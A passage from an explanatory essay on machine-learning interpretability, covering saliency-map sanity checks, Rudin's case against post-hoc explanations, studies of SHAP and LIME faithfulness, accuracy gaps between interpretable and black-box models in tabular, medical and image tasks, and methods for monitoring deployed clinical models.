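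Gradient maps changed in both tests, and so did maps from GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation gave nearly the same maps however many weights the researchers randomised. With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird stayed visible after they randomised much of the network, but the pattern of positive and negative pixels no longer matched the original. Adebayo and colleagues also ran a plain edge detector, which uses no model, and its output closely resembled some of the maps, so people had been mistaking outlines of the object for the network's reasons.

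Later work complicated the verdict on particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. On pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the right object and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tested that leave the gradients unmodified gave different explanations when the weights were randomized. Researchers still use the tests; *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, applies the random-weights test to a new kind of image model.

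Passing such a test shows only that a saliency map depends on the model, and the map may still leave out most of what a user needs. Rudin gives the example of a dog photograph whose saliency map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as its map for "transverse flute". A map can show where the network found its evidence without showing how that evidence supports one label over another.

### Must an explanation be wrong?

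Rudin's case against explanation methods is more general than any of these failures. With one unstated step filled in (the second), it runs:

1. An explanation that matched the black box on every input would be a full substitute for it, and nobody would need the black box.
2. People want explanations because the black box is too complicated to follow, so a useful explanation must be simpler.
3. A simpler explanation must therefore differ from the black box on some inputs.
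4. A reader who has only the explanation cannot tell whether the case at hand is one of them.
5. So the reader cannot trust the explanation, or the black box that it explains.

An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in 2016 that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, and they aimed for faithfulness near a single case instead.

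Rudin adds that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how it reaches them. Criminal history and age are correlated with race in her data on reoffending, so a second model could reproduce a risk score quite accurately with the rule "predict arrest because the person is black", even if the score never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions", which doesn't imply that they show how the original model works.

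The usual reply, that a summary can leave things out without misleading anyone, succeeds against the third premise. "With $14,000 in the bank, the model would have accepted you" is much simpler than the model, but it is true, so simplicity alone does not make an explanation wrong. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that science depends on deliberate distortions and argues that the real task is to separate useful idealisations from deceptive explanations. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) likewise accepts approximate explanations, provided that they are presented as approximations and researchers test them rigorously.

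Physicists can ignore friction in a calculation because they know when it matters, but a loan applicant given a simplified explanation of a bank's model doesn't know when the simplification matters. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this problem. It starts with all the models that would give the applicant the same prediction, and calls an explanation informative if the models it doesn't rule out form a less complex set, measured by how well the set can fit random noise. The paper proves that SHAP is uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is a decision tree, and that counterfactuals and gradients are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function. SHAP becomes informative if the tree is known to be shallow, and counterfactuals do if there is a known limit on how fast the model's output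 can change.

So a reader may learn almost nothing from a true explanation beyond the case itself, unless someone also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation changes little for similar cases. This partly supports Rudin, because the models that meet such conditions are often the ones that need explaining least. But a bank can supply what the fourth premise says is missing by disclosing a proven limit on its model's behaviour or issuing a card like the one above.

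Leonelli also objects that a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation made by a different system. This objection is fair for LIME but applies less well to a counterfactual, which the lender can confirm on the model itself. With either kind of explanation, the reader depends on the party that supplies it, and a model's owner can make its explanations look innocent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that an explanation offered as evidence of fairness proves only that someone generated an explanation.

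### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

If an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, it should be possible to predict the model's outputs from the explanation alone. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested this on 13 real datasets with four kinds of black box, including random forests and neural networks. For SHAP, they grouped the training cases by each input's value and averaged that input's SHAP contributions within each group, which gave one curve per input. To predict a new case, they read one number off each curve and added the numbers up. Apart from setting the overall level, they fitted nothing to the black box, so accurate predictions had to come from the explanation.

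R² measures how well the rebuilt predictor matched the black box on new cases. It is the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the predictor reproduces. A perfect match scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. SHAP scored 0.80 and LIME 0.54. Two older methods that draw curves directly, partial dependence and accumulated local effects, scored 0.70 and 0.71. Shuffling the values along the SHAP curves lowered the score to −0.42, which confirms that the test responds to what the curves contain.

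LIME scores low partly because its fitting procedure shrinks the weights, so its curves have roughly the right shape but are too flat. When Selbæk and Hammer rescaled each curve, LIME's score rose to 0.76 and SHAP's to 0.82. SHAP's lead also depends on the data. Partial dependence slightly beat SHAP on all five artificial datasets, where the inputs are independent and partial dependence is provably the best possible sum of curves. SHAP did better on the real datasets, where inputs are correlated.

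On the eight datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, they also measured how well each predictor ranked the real outcomes.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from accumulated local effects | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

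Selbæk and Hammer think these results count somewhat against Rudin's position. The black box was the most accurate predictor, and the SHAP curves contained nearly as much information about the outcomes as the additive model did. A user who keeps the black box and adds explanations therefore gains accuracy and loses little of what an interpretable model would have shown. They add that the results do not settle the dispute, because their score does not measure whether people can audit or contest a decision.

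In the same table, the predictor rebuilt from SHAP, which is also an additive model, performs slightly worse than the additive model fitted directly. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black box's remaining lead to interactions between inputs, which a sum of single-input curves cannot express. So these explanations leave out the part of the calculation that makes the black box more accurate. The directly fitted additive model can be read in full, and its AUC is 0.017 lower than the black box's.

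An average score also does not show that any individual explanation is faithful. An R² of 0.80 leaves a fifth of the variation unexplained, and the errors could be small for everyone or large for a few unusual applicants. The test also scores curves averaged over many people, while an applicant receives one set of contributions. Those contributions always add up to the applicant's own score, but invented contributions could have the same total. Selbæk and Hammer ran into the problem with averages in a fourteenth dataset. They left it out because the partial dependence curves for one model did far worse than guessing the average, and that single failure dominated the pooled results.

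Other ways of scoring explanations can be worse. The same study deliberately damaged explanations and tested how often six measures, including its own, scored the intact version higher. Its own measure did so about 97% of the time, roughly as often as the best of the established measures. Two others, which reward explanations for concentrating on a few inputs, scored the damaged version higher about two thirds of the time.

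### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of them, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the results conflict. One interviewee described a loan refusal where a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one explanation and weighed against it according to another.

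Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods. On a neural network trained on COMPAS data with only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on a model that sorted news articles by topic, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which large patches mattered, but the pixel-level explanations from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad were almost uncorrelated.

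Researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them. In 86% of the answers, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In the lending example above, the gradient at the applicant's position is 12 for the missed payment and 10 for the card balances. SHAP gives 7 and 5 from one baseline and 0 and 10 from another. All six numbers are correct, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while a Shapley value measures a comparison with someone else. It is a mistake to present any of them simply as "the reasons". *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different methods agree more often. This spares practitioners from having to choose between methods, but two methods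 can agree and both be unfaithful.

### What contributions cannot reveal

People often infer from a positive contribution that raising the input would raise the output, and from a contribution of zero that the input makes no difference. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that neither inference is reliable. It mentions a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

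A model with one input shows why. Suppose the input is 0 at the baseline and 1 in the case being explained. Because the contributions must add up to the difference in output, the only input receives f(1) − f(0), regardless of the model's outputs in between. If one model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, and another's climbs from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1, the input gets a contribution of 1 in both. But near the case being explained, raising the input increases the first model's output and decreases the second's.

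The theorem covers every method, including SHAP and integrated gradients, whose contributions add up in this way and which treats each input separately when the model is a sum of curves, one per input. For these methods, no rule based on the contributions alone can guarantee better results than random guessing about whether raising an input would raise or lower the output, or whether the input matters at all near this case. The proof generalises the example by keeping the model fixed near the case and changing it further away until the contribution reaches any chosen value.

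The theorem rests on two assumptions. The baseline must include some values outside the neighbourhood the user cares about, which it nearly always does. The family of possible models must also be flexible enough to bend in this way. This is true of neural networks but not of linear models, for which the methods give the right answer. The guarantee must also hold for every model in the family, including strange ones that nobody would train, so the theorem alone does not show that SHAP fails on ordinary models.

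Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. They trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets and asked both questions about individual inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. On the tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because the questions concerned small changes and those methods use only the model's behavior near the input.

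These results need not contradict SHAP's 0.80 in Selbæk and Hammer's test, because the two studies measure different things. A set of SHAP curves can reproduce most of the differences between applicants and still fail to show how a slight rise in income would affect one applicant. An auditor who wants to know what drives a lender's decisions overall therefore has some reason to trust SHAP, but an applicant who wants to know what to change has much less.

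*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes only that equally good models can rank the inputs differently, so it also applies to interpretable models, as the example of the two blood tests in the previous section suggests. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that separate scores for correlated inputs fail even on extremely simple functions, and proposes scoring the inputs in groups.

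For a specific question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly instead of using the contributions. To find out whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis, an analyst can vary the watermark many times and watch the output. If the watermark covers ten pixels and the model's output never changes faster than its input, about 20,000 runs would detect an effect of more than 1% at least nine times in ten, with no false alarms. A hospital or bank can do this on its own computers. A patient or a refused applicant usually cannot, because the owner decides who may query the model.

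## What interpretability costs in accuracy

A bank that puts up with approximate explanations usually does so because it expects its black box to be more accurate than anything readable. Whether it is depends on the dataset, so the claim needs a precise form: on a given dataset, how far does the best interpretable model fall below the best model of any kind? If A(f) is the AUC of model *f* on new cases, then

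gap = (highest A(f) among all models) − (highest A(f) among interpretable models).

The true accuracy gap between the best model of any kind and the best interpretable model is never negative, because models of any kind include the interpretable ones. Nobody can try every model, so studies compare the best ones that somebody trained. They overestimate the gap if they don't search thoroughly for an interpretable model, and underestimate it if they tune the black box badly.

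### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. She makes this claim mainly about tabular data with columns that are meaningful to people. On such data, she says, neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or rule lists once the inputs are well prepared. As an example of the opposite belief, she cites a chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart is not based on data, and its axes have no units.

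She draws on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text repair tickets, accounts of cables dating back to the 1890s, and results from a new programme of manhole inspections. When the data was held constant, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team made larger improvements by reading the models to find and correct errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, then training again. The most accurate predictors they found were small models with meaningful inputs.

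If this is typical, a comparison on a fixed dataset misses the main benefit of an interpretable model, which is helping people improve the data. But Rudin does not say how much accuracy improved, or how much a team using a black box with good explanations would have improved it. She also reports that she has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, despite working on many in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. Her experience is informative, but she is unusually good at building interpretable models.

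### Why a simple model might be there to find

Rudin also offers a reason to expect small gaps. Take all the models under consideration, let L(f) be the error of model *f* on the data, and let *f*\* be the model with the lowest error. The *Rashomon set* is every model that does almost as well:

R(ε) = { f : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε },

where ε is the loss of accuracy that the analyst will tolerate. The name comes from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Rudin argues that a finite dataset often permits a large Rashomon set, whose members reach similar accuracy while making different predictions. A large and varied set probably includes some functions that a simpler function can approximate well. The simpler function is then in the set too, so it is both readable and accurate.

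Noise helps make the set large. Suppose a model is right for 80% of 1,000 test patients. The standard error of that figure is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, so the test gives little reason to prefer this model to one that is right for 79%. Noise also makes it hard to tell chance from the fine detail that a complicated model could exploit. In chess endgames, by contrast, the position completely determines the result of perfect play, so more data keeps eliminating wrong models, and the remaining ones may all be complicated. The argument is therefore strongest for outcomes like loan defaults and heart attacks, which depend heavily on events that no record contains.

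The argument's weak step is inferring that at least one model is simple because many are equally accurate. A thousand neural networks could perform equally well and all be impossible to interpret. Rudin presents the argument as a theory that may or may not hold, and her main evidence is that very different algorithms often perform equally well. Two equally accurate models in a large Rashomon set can also disagree about a particular applicant, so a lender that chooses between them is partly choosing whom to refuse. Rudin prefers to see this choice as freedom for experts to pick the model they understand best.

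### A screening study with almost no gap

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the clearest ties in accuracy between interpretable and black-box models. It used the 2022 edition of a large American telephone health survey, in which 25,108 of 442,067 respondents (5.7%) said they had been diagnosed with a heart attack. The models had to identify these respondents from their other answers.

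Published models for this survey tend to have a reported AUC of about 0.89. The researchers suspected *target leakage*, in which an input is a consequence of the outcome. Two of the 39 inputs, a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a CT scan of the chest, were obvious candidates. Doctors often make that diagnosis or order that scan because of a heart attack, so a model that uses these inputs is partly relying on information that exists because the outcome has already occurred. The researchers trained ten classifiers with and without the two inputs, on five random splits of the data.

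| Model | AUC, all 39 inputs | AUC, 37 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL (tabular foundation model) | 0.8933 | 0.8440 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8933 | 0.8439 |
| Neural network | 0.8927 | 0.8432 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8930 | 0.8430 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.8925 | 0.8428 |
| Logistic regression with curves | 0.8912 | 0.8407 |
| Random forest | 0.8907 | 0.8407 |
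| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 |
| TabPFN v2 (tabular foundation model) | 0.8905 | 0.8395 |

Removing the two inputs lowered every model's score by about 0.05, and all ten scores were then within 0.0045 of each other. The choice of inputs affected the score about ten times as much as the choice of model. The researchers had decided which inputs to distrust before they trained any models, so interpretability did not help them catch the leak.

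They also tested whether the EBM was *non-inferior*. An ordinary test for a difference between two models can miss a real one when the study is small. A non-inferiority test instead checks whether the data rule out the EBM being worse by more than a margin set in advance, here 0.005. The data ruled this out against all nine other models, with every selection of inputs. The EBM also scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL needed about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

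The result is strong for this survey, but there was very little room for a black box to do better. Plain logistic regression came within 0.0035 of the best model, so the answers evidently contain few complicated patterns that help with this prediction. The study cannot show what an EBM would lose on data that do contain them. Its foundation models are also early ones, and TabPFN v2 was at a disadvantage because it used samples of 10,000 respondents, while TabICL used all 265,240 in the training set. The outcome is a past heart attack that the respondent survived and knew about, so the models do not predict who will have one next.

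The same study also tested explanation methods on an EBM, whose true importance scores are available from its own curves. LIME's list of the ten most important inputs overlapped with the true list by a score of 0.45, or about six inputs in common, and larger samples did not help. KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, did better, and its ranking moved closer to the true one as the sample grew.

### Repairing the gap between women and men

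Bin Tareaf and colleagues set the EBM's threshold to catch at least 85% of heart attacks overall. At that threshold, it caught 89.0% of heart attacks in men and 75.4% in women. Averaged over the five splits, the difference between men and women was 12.8 percentage points for the EBM and 12.7 for XGBoost.

Deleting every term that involved sex, including pair terms, left a difference of 4.3 points because other inputs carry some of the same information. When the researchers edited those terms and shifted the baseline for each sex, the difference fell to 1.0 point. Overall specificity fell from 67.9% to 66.4%.

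Ordinary methods worked just as well. Setting separate thresholds for women and men reduced the EBM's difference to 1.3 points, and retraining it on reweighted data reduced it to 0.9. The same two methods left XGBoost with differences of 1.1 and 1.2 points, so a hospital with a black box could also have reduced the difference. The EBM's advantage was that people could see what they were changing. Its pair terms showed sex interacting with age, general health and smoking, and the software kept a reversible record of every edit.

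Each of these repairs had a drawback. Men report more heart attacks than women, so when the model detects the same share of cases in each sex, a larger share of the women it flags are false alarms. The difference between the sexes in positive predictive value widened from 3.8 points to 7.0. With either kind of model, a hospital has to decide whether unequal detection or unequal predictive value matters more.

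### Where black boxes win on tables

A single tie is weak evidence about tabular data in general. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) kept 51 of 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and rejected the rest as duplicates, unrealistic or otherwise unsuitable. It tested up to 200 settings for most types of model and then tried combining the best ones. Its leaderboard uses Elo ratings, as in chess, and a random forest with default settings is rated 1,000. A model rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 91% of datasets.

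In 2025 the EBM's best entry ranked 22nd of 44. The table compares it with some of the other entries, all tuned and combined in the same way.

| Model | Elo | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM | 1,532 | 8.3% |
| EBM | 1,292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | 1,201 | 14.9% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 919 | 30.6% |

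The last column is more useful here, because Elo counts wins and ignores their size. TabICL's lead of 0.001 over the EBM in the heart-attack study would count as much as a lead of 0.1. For yes-or-no outcomes, TabArena defines error as 1 − AUC. If the EBM had an AUC of 0.80 on some dataset, an error 14.4% lower would mean an AUC of about 0.83. The 14.4% figure exaggerates the gap to any particular rival, since the "best method" is whichever of the 44 entries won on that dataset, and even the top-rated entry fell 6.4% short of it. Still, the EBM did worse on average than good black boxes, though much better than a linear model. Its entry also averages the predictions of many EBMs, which would be harder to read than a single one.

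Tabular foundation models have since pulled further ahead. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report from the company Neuralk-AI, describes one such model. The company generated artificial tables from random networks of causes and effects, and trained a neural network with 213 million parameters to fill in their missing labels. Given a real table, the model reads the labelled rows and predicts the remaining labels in one pass, with no further training. It ranked fourth of 109 entries on the TabArena leaderboard of 16 November 2026. The best LightGBM entry had ranked 25th of 99 a month earlier, according to *TabAbax* (2026), which presents another tabular foundation model.

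Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a page that tracks the leaderboard, listed the EBM at a rating of 1,272 in June 2026, compared with 1,433 for LightGBM and 1,673 for TabPFN-3, the leading single model. Those ratings imply that the EBM would lose to LightGBM on about 72% of datasets and to TabPFN-3 on about 91%.

An additive model can lose accuracy even when the underlying pattern is simple. In an artificial example, an outcome depends on eight yes-or-no inputs and happens whenever an even number of them are "yes". Knowing any one or two inputs leaves the chance at 50%, so every curve in an additive model would be flat, as would every heat map for a pair, and its AUC would be 0.5. The Neuralk-AI report includes this puzzle in a set of tests built to break foundation models, and only three of the models tested solved it. But the pattern is easy to put into words, and a person who guessed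 the right form could write a perfect model in one line. The loss here comes from choosing an additive form, and a search restricted to additive models would never reveal that.

Real tables are rarely so extreme. In Selbæk and Hammer's comparison, described in the previous section, the additive model's AUC was 0.017 below the black box's.

TabArena also leaves out building better inputs, the kind of work that mattered most in New York. Erickson and colleagues tested the datasets as they stood, and they acknowledge that better inputs could raise accuracy and change the ranking. Black boxes might gain from better inputs too, so the omission weakens the evidence against Rudin but doesn't reverse it.

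### Which tables, and which interpretable model

Some comparisons support Rudin's view. Kruschel and colleagues tested seven kinds of additive model against seven standard machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. Billa and colleagues describe the results as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, although they note that the study left out other kinds of interpretable model.

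Billa and colleagues' own study of 216 datasets compared only interpretable models, so it cannot measure the accuracy gap with black-box models, but it does help with half of that comparison, finding the best interpretable model. On the 137 datasets with a numerical outcome, the EBM performed best, closely followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. On the 79 with a yes-or-no outcome, the EBM had a slight edge and most of the others performed similarly. For yes-or-no outcomes, Billa and colleagues could not predict which model would perform best from dataset features such as size and how much the two classes overlap. An analyst who wants the best interpretable classifier therefore has to train several kinds and compare them. If a single decision tree is less accurate than a neural network, that doesn't establish how much accuracy interpretability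 sacrifices, because another interpretable model might do better than the tree.

Results also depend on how a study splits its data. Most benchmarks pick test rows at random, so the test cases come from the same hospitals and years as the training cases. *Beyond IID* (2026) assembled 142 datasets and, where the real use called for it, tested models on later dates or on groups they had never seen, such as a new hospital. Its three main foundation models did best on small tables and random splits. Tuned trees and ordinary neural networks beat them on new groups and on tables with more than 100,000 rows. Several of the researchers had helped build the foundation models, which makes the unfavourable findings more credible.

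This gives a hospital some reason to think it needn't buy the newest black box, but it doesn't show that a readable model would do as well. The study did not include the EBM, and the models that beat the foundation models were mostly black boxes too. Foundation models have also improved since then. *TabAbax* reports that by October 2026 newer ones held the leading places on the same 142 datasets combined, and the best LightGBM entry was 19th of 41.

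### Images

Individual pixels mean nothing to people, so researchers who want an interpretable image model have to make the network produce intermediate outputs that people can name.

The bird classifiers from Rudin's group are *prototype networks*, which add a layer to the end of an ordinary image network. During training, this layer picks out prototypes, which are parts of the images that are typical of each class, such as the head of a blue jay, and the network learns a measure of similarity between image parts. To classify a new photograph, the network compares parts of it with the prototypes, multiplies each similarity by a weight, and adds up the results to get the score it actually uses for each species. Rudin reports that these networks are harder to train and about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. *This Looks Like That* (2019) tested them on 200 species of birds and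 found a loss of at most 3.5 percentage points.

*Concept bottlenecks* explain their answers with words instead of example pictures. The network first predicts a list of human-chosen concepts, such as wing colour or the presence of a bone spur, and then predicts the answer from that list alone. A doctor who disagrees about the bone spur can change that entry and see the new answer. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) found in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that this did not reduce accuracy in grading arthritis from knee X-rays. On bird photographs, the error rate rose from about 17.5% to 20%. Someone also has to spend time labelling the concepts in the training images, which an ordinary network does not require.

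The clearest medical comparison is between Mirai, a neural network that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer from her mammograms, and *AsymMirai* (Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, 2024). AsymMirai keeps the part of Mirai that extracts features from the images and replaces the rest with a simple comparison between the left breast and the right. Its score depends on how much the tissue differs at matching places, and it can show where the difference is greatest. AsymMirai's AUC was 0.79 for cancer within one year, against 0.84 for Mirai, and 0.66 for cancer within five years, against 0.71.

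A radiologist can check AsymMirai's reasoning by looking at the two places, and such a simple idea retains a surprising amount of Mirai's accuracy. But the gap of 0.05 is ten times the margin in the heart-attack study.

All three designs are also only partly readable. A network still determines how similar two bird heads are, whether a bone spur is present, or how different two patches of tissue look, and nobody can follow that step, so the problem of opaque inputs remains. Partial readability can still be valuable. Rudin cites a network that had learned to use the word "portable", which some X-ray machines print on the image, as a clue to pneumonia. A model that displayed the parts of the image it relied on would have revealed this.

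### What a small gap means in missed cases

Bin Tareaf and colleagues also applied their 2022 models, with the thresholds unchanged, to 430,755 people from the 2023 survey, using 34 inputs that both surveys shared. Differences in the third decimal place of an AUC are hard to picture, so the next table converts three of those results into counts for 100,000 people, of whom 5,440 had had a heart attack.

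| Model | AUC | Missed heart attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8378 | 760 | 33,000 |
| EBM | 0.8395 | 770 | 32,530 |
| TabICL | 0.8411 | 780 | 31,960 |

The EBM's AUC is 0.0016 below TabICL's. At these thresholds, the EBM missed slightly fewer heart attacks but raised about 570 more false alarms per 100,000 patients, less than 2% more than TabICL. Few clinics would care about the extra false alarms if the next step were a short phone call, but they would matter if it were an invasive test.

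To see the effect on missed cases alone, hold the number of false alarms fixed. Assume that the scores of sick and healthy people follow two bell curves of equal width. Then

sensitivity = Φ( √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC) − c ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value, and *c* is the cut-off, measured from the centre of the healthy group. With an AUC of 0.843 and a sensitivity of 85%, *c* comes to 0.39, which implies a specificity of 65%. The study's models were close to that, so the assumption is reasonable here.

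If the AUC is lower by 0.005, the full margin the study allowed, and *c* stays the same, sensitivity falls from 85.0% to 84.3%. For every 1,000 people who have had a heart attack, the model then misses 157 instead of 150.

The same calculation for breast cancer gives a very different answer. If a clinic chose a cut-off at which Mirai caught 85% of the cancers that appear within a year, AsymMirai would catch about 78% with the same number of false alarms. It would miss roughly 70 more of every 1,000 cancers. A clinic might still prefer AsymMirai if radiologists who could follow its reasoning caught more of its mistakes, but the AUCs don't show whether they would, so someone would have to measure it.

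### Two rules for sellers of black boxes

The stricter of Rudin's two proposed policies would ban deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box anyway could count as false advertising. She expects companies to object, because anyone can copy a published model and its creator could not charge for each prediction. She therefore proposes paying creators a lump sum and releasing the model to the public.

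A regulator enforcing this rule would first have to define "equally well". In the heart-attack study, the rule would bar TabICL and CatBoost if the margin were 0.005, because the EBM is non-inferior to both. With no margin, TabICL's lead of 0.001 might keep it on the market. The regulator would also have to choose the measure, because two models with the same AUC can differ in calibration or in how many women's heart attacks they miss. The test cases would have to resemble the intended use, so a hospital product would usually need testing on patients from hospitals that contributed no training data.

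Then someone has to look for the interpretable model. Finding a single good one is enough to trigger the ban, but a failed search does little to prove that none exists. CORELS can certify that no better rule list exists for a given dataset and set of conditions, but no method can do this for every kind of interpretable model, and the eight-input puzzle shows that a search can miss a perfect one. The seller has no reason to search hard, so the rule would depend on competitors, academics or the regulator to search, and they would all need the data.

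The milder proposal requires an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Nobody has to define equal accuracy, and buyers can judge whether the difference justifies using a black box. The seller has to train interpretable models and test them on the same cases as the black box. Rudin hopes the risk of public criticism would make sellers do this carefully.

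That hope needs some support from the rule itself, because a careless comparison favors the product. On TabArena, tuning and combining raised the EBM's rating from 1,202 to 1,292, so a seller who ran it once with default settings would overstate the product's lead. Since Billa and colleagues could not predict which readable classifier would win on a given dataset, a seller making a serious comparison would test several kinds and report how much tuning each received. The seller would also need to let an outside auditor rerun the comparison on the same test data. Rudin's proposal does not require all of this, and many sellers would resist such a requirement, especially where the data are medical records or loan files.

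## How monitors check a deployed model

A hospital or lender that buys a black-box model can still look for the cases the model gets wrong. A monitor has three parts: a signal, a threshold and an action. The signal is a number the monitor computes for each case or batch of cases. The threshold sets which values count as a problem. The action may be to show a warning, withhold the output, hand the case to a person or switch to a backup. In the lending example at the start, the signal was the entropy of the predicted probability, the threshold was 0.8, and the action was a yellow flag for the loan officer. Each part can change without the others. With a threshold of 0.95, for example, the score of 0.68 would no longer get a flag.

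### Signals and what they require

| Signal | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|
| Distance of the input from the training data | The inputs, and the training data or a substitute for them |
| The model's stated uncertainty | The output probability; some methods also need the model's weights |
| Agreement with independent models | The inputs and outputs, and labelled cases for training the other models |
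| Rules that the output must satisfy | The outputs, and sometimes permission to run extra test cases |
| Drift statistics | A log of inputs or outputs over many cases |

A model tends to be less reliable on inputs unlike those it learned from, so distance is a natural warning sign. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested such a signal on past chest X-rays from a British hospital trust that they ran through two commercial tools. They did not use the tools' training data. Instead, they measured how far each X-ray was from the trust's other X-rays. A separate network turned each image into a long list of numbers, which they condensed into 27 uncorrelated scores, scaled so that each had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The distance, called Hotelling's T², is then

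T² = z₁² + z₂² + … + z₂₇²,

which averages about 27. Of 898 X-rays, 78 exceeded the threshold of 53.3, and about 90% of those had a real quality problem, most often a badly positioned patient. But the threshold came from the top tenth of the scores, so the monitor would have flagged a similar number of X-rays however good they were. The study also did not check whether the tools made more mistakes on the flagged ones.

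A monitor can compute entropy from the model's probability alone, but other measures of uncertainty require access to the network. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, runs the network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answer varies. A hospital usually cannot do this with a commercial product. The brain-haemorrhage detector that Fang and colleagues studied outputs only a yes or no and a list of suspicious slices, so a monitor cannot compute even entropy.

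Checking predictions against a rule is often the easiest way to monitor a model. For example, a lender could rerun every application with one more missed payment and flag any case in which the predicted risk falls. The lender doesn't need access to the model's weights, but the model's owner has to permit the extra run. A model that passes this check can still make badly wrong predictions.

Monitors use drift statistics to look for changes across many cases. For each finding, such as a mass in the chest, Luis and colleagues estimated the probability that a tool would normally report it for a patient of a given age and sex. They kept a running total, called a CUSUM chart, to test whether the odds of a positive result had doubled. If the normal probability is 10%, each positive result adds log(2/1.1), or 0.60, and each negative result subtracts log(1.1), or 0.10. The total tends to fall while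 the tool behaves as before, but if the odds have doubled, it tends to climb until it crosses a limit and raises an alarm.

The charts raised alarms for three findings with one tool and one finding with the other. Some of these alarms may be due to chance, because each chart had about a 5% probability of a false alarm and the researchers did not correct for the number of charts. At that rate, 40 charts on stable tools would produce about two false alarms. Even a real alarm does not identify the cause, because the patients may have changed in ways that age and sex do not capture.

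Luis and colleagues also monitored the people who used the tools. At a second trust, four doctors accepted about 70% of the tools' outputs at the start and, according to the fitted trend, about 83% after ten sessions. Without the correct diagnoses, it is impossible to tell whether the doctors had learned when to trust the tools or had stopped checking them. The readers at the first trust, who worked in dedicated sessions, showed no such trend. The researchers could not compare drift in the tools at the two trusts, because the platform deleted raw data after 30 days and they collected the second trust's data too late.

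### Five networks that check a haemorrhage detector

The haemorrhage monitor mentioned at the start, Stanford's Ensembled Monitoring Model, uses agreement between models as its signal. It monitors a commercial detector that is cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and whose design and training data are secret. Fang and colleagues trained five networks of different designs on 18,370 public CT scans, then ran them alongside the detector on 2,919 scans from their own institution. *npj Digital Medicine* published the study in October 2025, but the figures below come from the May 2025 preprint.

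The number of networks that match the detector's answer determines how much confidence a radiologist should have in it.

| Detector's result | Increased confidence | Similar confidence | Decreased confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | All 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0 to 2 agree |
| No bleed | All 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | None agree |

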